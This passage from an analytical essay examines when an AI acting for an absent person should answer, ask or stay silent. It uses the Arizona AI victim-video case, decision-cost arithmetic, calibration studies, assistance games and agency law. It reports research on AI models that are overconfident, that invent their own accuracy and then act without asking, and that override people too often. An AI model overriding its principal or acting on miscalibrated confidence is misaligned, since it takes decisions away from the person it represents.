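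S has a longer record. Suppose a personalised predictor gives a 65% chance that she would want the feeding to continue, whereas most similar women would want it to stop. Disagreeing with the base rate is not evidence that the predictor is right, since a bad predictor would also disagree with it. But suppose this predictor cites a message S wrote after visiting an uncle in a similar condition. If the estimate drops to 40% without that message, and otherwise stays near 65% however the doctors word the question, the prediction rests on something S thought about a comparable case, and her husband and parents could read the message themselves.

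That is about as faithful as an extrapolation for S could be, but it would still be an inference, which Funer and Hempeler rank below a directive. If the 65% came from thousands of posts and purchases and no one could say which mattered, the doctors might still treat it as a statistic, but they should not tell her parents that S would have wanted the feeding. Either way, S cannot endorse or reject the estimate. Her family may also find a number hard to resist, a worry that Earp and colleagues attribute to Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and her co-authors.

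Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey dead at a red light in Arizona in 2021. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, was struggling to write a statement for the sentencing in May 2025 when, as she told NPR in OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), she "couldn't help hear his voice in my head". She wrote what she thought he would have said, and the family used AI to make a video in which his likeness spoke her words. Wales guessed Pelkey's views herself, and the AI supplied only a face and a voice.

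The figure in the video explained that AI had recreated it, then told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." Martinson's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (2025) reports that nearly 50 people had submitted written statements on Pelkey's behalf and ten more spoke in court, so the judge had plenty of other evidence about his character. Judge Todd Lang said he loved the video and felt that the forgiveness was genuine. Springfield News-Sun's *AI-generated video gave victim a voice at his killer's sentencing in Arizona* quotes him telling the family that they had let Pelkey speak "from his heart as you saw it". He seems to have known that the words were the family's and still credited them to Pelkey. He gave Horcasitas ten and a half years for manslaughter, the longest term available and more than the prosecution had asked for.

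On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered a new one. The state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother and because it agreed with something he had written, which another brother read out in court. The state and the family also argued that the video clearly credited Wales as its author (Mealey's, *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal*, 2026). The judges allowed the video's real footage of Pelkey but objected to the rest because it presented his sister's imagined statements as coming directly from him (Brown, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, 2026).

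Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed and Pelkey's own voice. The figure in the video had called it "a true representation" of who he was, and the judges held that "no disclaimer could cure that error". They couldn't say exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but they found that it had played a role and made the hearing unfair. Their concern was fairness to Horcasitas, so the ruling doesn't decide what anyone owes Pelkey.

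Wales's script might do quite well on the tests. She drew on a lifetime of knowing her brother, she would presumably have written something different for another man, and she attributed his forgiveness to his faith. If the state was right about his earlier statement, he had expressed something similar himself. But all five tests apply to the content of an answer, and the fault in the video was that Pelkey appeared to be speaking. In the table's terms, Wales made a prediction that may have been faithful, and the AI turned it into an event, a speech by Pelkey to the man who killed him. Wales has said she is ready to read the same words herself at the new sentencing, where the judge would hear them as her account of her brother.

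## When should an AI answer, ask or stay silent?

The tests for fabrication apply to answers an AI has already given. Before the meeting, the tenant's AI has to decide whether to answer for her, message her to ask, or stay silent.

### The cost of a wrong vote

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for an AI that can either act on its own prediction or pass the decision to a person. It should act alone only if

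chance of being wrong × cost of an error < cost of asking

In other words, its chance of being right has to be above

1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

Suppose a wrong vote on cameras would cause the tenant 10 units of trouble, and answering a message would cause her 2. The AI started from even priors and estimated a 55% chance that she would vote yes. If it votes yes, the expected trouble is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 units. Asking causes only 2, so it should ask. It may vote without asking only when it is more than 80% sure of her answer.

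The AI should ask her even if it can't tell which prior is right, because asking is also the better choice under the other two priors used earlier. Those priors gave forecasts of 76% and 34%, so voting without asking her would have an expected loss of 2.4 or 3.4. Even if the AI also knew whether she wanted a camera at the street door, it would pass 80% in only one of the six cases worked out earlier.

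Whether the AI should answer depends as much on the penalties assigned to mistakes and to asking as on its forecast. If the vote commits the building to a long contract and a mistake carries a penalty of 50, the AI needs to be 96% sure. If the vote is about the colour of the stairwell and the penalty is 3, the threshold falls to 33%. The more likely of two answers always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so the AI would never need to ask about the stairwell. Somebody has to choose these numbers, and a developer who wants an assistant that rarely interrupts has a reason to set the penalty for mistakes low. The tenant could instead tell the AI once which kinds of vote she wants to hear about.

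One mistake may also be worse than the other. Suppose a camera she didn't want would do her 20 units of harm, while a vote against one she did want would do her 5. If the AI forecasts a 55% chance that she wants the camera, the expected harm is 9 units from voting yes and 2.75 from voting no. If the AI can't reach her, it should vote no as her trustee, rather than report her view, since she would probably have said yes.

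### Does the AI know when it is guessing?

The rule works only if the AI is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence turn out to be right. If the tenant's AI is 80% confident when its real chance of being right is 65%, it will vote without asking her, at an expected loss of 3.5, when asking would have meant a loss of only 2. An underconfident AI will ask her questions it could have answered itself.

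Selective prediction means answering only above a chosen level of confidence. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) traces the idea back to 1970. A higher threshold usually reduces errors among the answers given, but also reduces coverage, the share of questions answered. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that selective prediction doesn't strictly require calibration, since the system only has to rank its answers from most to least likely to be right. The tenant's AI does need a calibrated probability, because it has to weigh that probability against the downside of asking.

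A model that answers only when it is highly certain may have to leave most questions unanswered. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024), an early test on particular people, gave models a profile of a real person, asked which of two answers that person would prefer, and had the models rate their certainty from 1 to 100. On opinion survey questions, GPT-4 was right 80% of the time when it rated its certainty as high and 60% of the time otherwise. But it was highly certain about only 480 of 3,015 predictions. With the tenant's costs, it would have had to ask about the other 84%, and the predictions it was highly certain about would only just have reached the threshold. The weaker GPT-3.5 was highly certain nearly every time, but it was right about 57% of the time whether it was certain or not.

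Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) built a working system that follows this rule, described in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*. They gave GPT-4o the answers of 88 American crowd workers to 25 demographic questions and three surveys, then had it predict 43 more answers on a seven-point scale. The system answered a question when GPT-4o gave its prediction a probability above 75%, and otherwise left the question to the person. It answered 51.1% of the questions. The average error was 1.22 points over all predictions and 0.97 over those the system used, which implies about 1.5 over the rest.

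The twin's confidence therefore carried some information. But the twin may have been confident mainly about questions that most people answer alike, in which case its confidence reflected a strong base rate. Chan and colleagues do not compare its errors with those from guessing the most common answer. Only 5.7% of participants fully trusted the system, and 42% wanted to monitor its decisions.

Newer models differ widely in when they hand a decision to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting loan approvals, hotel cancellations and which of two films a particular person would rate higher. For each case, they told the model how accurate a simple prediction method was, then measured how often the model handed over the decision. GPT-5-mini handed over half of its decisions when the stated accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano handed over half when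 it was 91%. For two versions of Qwen3.5, the figures were 56% and 81%. A tenant who switched models could therefore get a representative that decides far more or far less on its own, without anyone having chosen that change.

When the researchers left out the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and situation. Training one model on worked examples of the cost calculation made its decisions almost perfect, even on the film task, which it had not trained on. But this worked only when the prompt included an accuracy figure. Without one, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. The tenant's AI would have the same problem, because nobody can tell it how accurate its guess about her is.

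Studies of factual questions help explain such errors. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's, even when that answer was wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's decisions to abstain depended mainly on its confidence and hardly at all on how hard the question was. The two findings are compatible because a model can act on its confidence even when that confidence is too high.

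An AI that speaks for someone also has to judge whether a remark in her record is relevant to the question. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), models with several stored preferences were about 40% behind humans at judging which ones applied. When asked for a gift for a cat, one model drew on the user's liking for lively reunions and leaned towards party ideas. More capable base models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, so a stronger model might give too much weight to the tenant's views on quiet hours.

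Some methods rely less on the model's own confidence estimates. *AI YOU Town* (2026) has a language model pick out evidence about a person's personality, then uses a separate Bayesian calculation to determine how far each piece should move the estimate. This improved calibration more than accuracy. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets the threshold for answering using test questions with known answers and adds a margin for chance variation, so that the error rate among the answers given very probably stays below a chosen limit. A developer could use this method to promise at most one wrong vote in ten. But the promise would hold only on average across tenants, so most of the wrong votes could still fall on the few whose views are unusual.

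### An AI that gains by asking

The cost rule treats asking as a nuisance that the AI accepts to avoid a worse one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead makes learning about the person part of the AI's aim. In its model, now usually called an assistance game, a person and an AI receive the same reward, which depends on what the person values. Only the person knows those values. The AI starts with a probability for each possibility and does better as it learns more, so it has a reason to ask without a separate instruction.

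The person also has a reason to teach the robot what she values, so her choices can differ from those she would make alone. In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Alone, she would make two paperclips, but a robot that took this at face value would make 90 more, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.04 but shows the robot that she hardly minds which she gets, and it makes 50 of each, worth 50. An AI could misread the tenant's record in the same way if it didn't know which remarks she had made to teach it.

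Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, calculate what an AI gains by waiting for permission. It can act at once, propose the action and let the person block it, or do nothing. If U is the value of the action to her and doing nothing is worth 0, the gain from proposing it is the smaller of

P(U > 0) × average U when positive

and

P(U < 0) × average loss when negative

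Suppose a yes vote is worth 5 to the tenant if she wants cameras and −5 if she doesn't. If the AI forecasts a 55% chance that she wants them, voting yes has an expected benefit of 2.75 and an expected harm of 2.25. Asking "May I vote yes?" gains 2.25 because she can prevent that harm by refusing. If she can also tell the AI to vote no, asking gains 4.5, as under the cost rule. The AI should therefore ask how she would vote instead of asking her to approve its guess.

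The gain from asking for permission shrinks as the AI becomes more certain, to only 0.05 at a forecast of 99%. It can also disappear if the person's answers are unreliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. In the tenant's case, suppose her reply matches her settled view only 75% of the time. The expected loss from asking is then 2 for the interruption plus 2.5 for the remaining errors, and this total of 4.5 equals the expected loss from guessing.

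An AI may be wrong about either condition. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) found that a robot becomes overconfident and overrides a person too often when its model omits something she cares about. An AI that explains the tenant's record only by security and privacy could make this mistake if she actually distrusts her landlord. Including irrelevant considerations made the robot more obedient than necessary, which is usually the safer error. The paper also proposes treating the refusal of a first order as a warning sign. A robot using one common method of estimation should follow almost any first order, so if it refuses one, its model is probably missing something.

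If a single AI acts for the whole building, people may also have a reason to mislead it. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that people who share an AI may act strategically when it tries to learn what they want. A tenant who mildly dislikes cameras might claim to dread them so that the AI gives her view more weight.

### Choosing the question

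A question is worth asking only if the answer could improve the decision by more than the trouble of giving it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model estimate this before each question. The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, imagines the possible replies and works out the best action after each one. The value of a question is then

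expected result after the reply − expected result of acting now

If the AI starts from even priors, asking the earlier question about a camera at the street door would lower its chance of a wrong vote on the hallway from 45% to 32%. That improvement is worth 1.3, which is less than the burden of 2 that a question puts on the tenant. Asking about the hallway itself is worth 4.5, which is more than that burden.

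In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It still relies on the model's predictions of the person's replies, so a model that is wrong about the tenant will also be wrong about which questions would correct the error.

A question is worth more if its answer helps with several votes. The street-door question would be worth 2.6 if it helped equally with two votes, which is enough to justify asking it. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) trains web agents to consider how an answer could help with later tasks. For example, an agent booking a hotel can consider the value of knowing the user's seat preference for a later flight. Removing the penalty for asking from the calculation led the agent to ask 1.79 times as many questions.

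A few well-chosen questions can reveal most of what a long questionnaire would. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 5,652 Americans and Britons to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and immigration. After each answer, its system chose the next question by estimating which would most improve its predictions of the answers it had to predict, and it stopped when any remaining question would add little. It asked about eight of 131 questions on average and obtained 93.5% of the improvement that a person's full set of answers would have brought. On another survey, it obtained 62.5% with about a quarter of the questions.

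These percentages are shares of a modest improvement, since knowing a person's full answers raised accuracy on the World Values Survey by less than ten points. In the other survey, personalising the predictions lowered accuracy by 3.7 points where the person held the majority view. The system also relies on thousands of other people's answers to identify which questions are informative. A developer would therefore need many tenants' views on cameras before the method could choose eight good questions for this tenant.

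The person also has to be able to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) found that one popular method made people choose between robot movements that looked almost identical, while questions chosen for how much information the answers would give were easier and taught the robot more. *Vision* (2026) suggests fitting the question to what the AI doesn't know. If it is relying on what people in general want, it might ask whether the person usually likes the blinds closed in the afternoon. If it knows that but not what they are doing, it might ask whether they are working at their screen. The tenant's AI doesn't know what she thinks of hallway cameras, so it should ask her and tell her who would keep the footage.

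### Permission to vote

Permission is separate from accuracy. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has detailed rules about permission. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority to take an action if it "reasonably believes", from what the principal (the person it acts for) has said or done towards it, that the principal wants it to take that action. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* divides this into two requirements: the belief must be reasonable, and it must rest on the principal's own words or conduct. A survey of other tenants may support an accurate forecast, but it cannot meet the second requirement.

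The *Restatement*'s rules are a useful guide for anyone designing an AI representative, even though it describes agents who consent to the role and owe loyalty, a description that fits software badly.

Agency law allows an agent to deal with subjects that the principal never mentioned. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent with an urgent delivery and no instructions on how to send it, who probably has implied authority to use an expensive courier. Open Casebook discusses whether an instruction to repair a car's brakes would cover ordering parts, or opening a laboratory to invent better ones. The tenant's instruction would cover a vote on cameras if she said "Vote for me on anything to do with the building", but not if she said "Vote for quiet hours". The broad instruction lets the AI vote, but a 55% estimate that she would say yes still doesn't entitle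 it to report a yes as her wish.

Irreversible decisions call for a stricter reading of a person's instructions. A casual "vote for me" plausibly covers a month's trial of cameras, but less plausibly a ten-year contract. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the law recognises agency without consent in narrow cases of necessity, but a vote that could wait a day for the person's reply would hardly qualify.

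Under the *Restatement*, an agent's authority also ends, without anybody withdrawing it, when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. If the tenant told her AI to vote for her when the building had a different landlord, or before she let her flat to somebody else, the AI should check again even if its forecast hasn't changed. She can revoke its authority at any time by telling it. But her neighbours may reasonably believe it still speaks for her until they hear otherwise, so the AI or its developer should tell the meeting too.

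### What silence costs

If the AI can't reach the tenant, it can abstain. Nobody will then attribute a false view to her, and the minutes will correctly show that she gave none. But the other votes will decide the matter, even if she would have cared a great deal about it.

On the figures used above, a right vote is worth 5 to her, a wrong one −5 and an abstention 0. Voting yes on a 55% forecast is worth 0.5 on average, slightly more than silence. If a wrong vote would also lead the neighbours to believe something false about her, and that harm counts as 2, the average falls by 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 to −0.4, and silence becomes better. At a forecast of 80%, voting is worth 3 on average, or 2.6 with the same harm included. The case for silence is therefore strongest when the forecast is near 50%.

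Silence isn't always neutral, either. If the cameras need the support of most of the building's forty tenants, not just most of those voting, an abstention has the same effect as a no.

Abstaining can also distort the total when many people rely on AIs. Imagine that 24 tenants want cameras and 16 don't. The AIs are confident about 20 of the supporters, whose views are typical, but only four of the opponents. If every other AI abstains, support appears to be 83% when it is really 60%. Abstaining when notes are too thin, as the agents in *Habermolt* do, is sensible for each user, but it may disproportionately exclude people with unusual views.

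### Between a vote and silence

If the AI labels its guess, the neighbours can learn the tenant's likely view without mistaking it for her decision. "Her AI thinks she would probably vote yes" is honest but leaves out the evidence for the guess. In *From Role to Person*, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) studied AI twins that answer for absent colleagues. They found that someone who doubts an answer can't reliably tell whether the fault lies in how the system describes the person, what it knows about them, or the model itself. A useful label would therefore include the evidence, such as the tenant's remarks about locks and inspections.

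A stated probability is more exact, and the meeting could count a 55% chance of a yes as 0.55 of a yes and 0.45 of a no. If the forecasts were calibrated, forty tenants who were each 55% likely to vote yes would give an expected 22 votes in favour. That total is a reasonable forecast of a poll, but it isn't a record of anyone's decision.

A provisional vote counts unless the person changes it before a deadline. Fulay and colleagues propose notifying shareholders of each vote and the reasons for it, and letting them correct the AI's misreadings. *Vision* suggests quick replies such as "not true for me" or "do not use this information". Liquid democracy, in which people can vote directly or choose someone to vote for them, is a precedent. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (2025) describes software that automatically suspends a delegation once the person votes.

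Whether an AI should answer, ask or stay silent depends on whether people reply. The figures below are based on an assumed loss of 2 to the tenant for correcting a vote, and they exclude the time she spends reading notices.

| What the AI does at a 55% forecast | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Votes yes alone | 4.5 |
| Abstains | 5.0 |
| Asks and follows her reply | 2.0 |
| Votes provisionally, and she corrects 1 in 11 mistakes | 4.2 |
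| Votes provisionally, and she corrects 8 in 10 mistakes | 1.6 |

For a provisional vote to be better than asking her, she would have to correct at least about 70% of mistakes. On Habermolt's platform, about one user in eleven had ever revised an opinion, though many may have had nothing to correct. The meeting would also have to wait for the deadline before acting on the result. If the landlord orders the cameras the same evening, her right to correct the vote will do little good.

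The AI could also pass the vote to a friend whom the tenant has named. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that research on handing decisions to human experts usually accounts for the expert's accuracy. If the friend guessed correctly 68% of the time, as relatives do for patients, the expected loss would be 3.2, which is worse than asking the tenant but better than the AI's guess. The friend could also listen to the discussion and be held accountable for the vote afterwards. But the tenant must choose the friend, not the AI, because the *Restatement* lets an agent appoint a substitute only if it has authority to do so.

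She can settle most of this when she sets up the AI, by saying which votes it may cast alone and whom it should ask if she doesn't reply. Before the meeting about the cameras, it should message her, explain who would keep the footage and ask how she wants to vote. If she doesn't answer in time and hasn't named anyone else to ask, it can read out what she said about locks and inspections, say that she hasn't given a view on cameras, and abstain.
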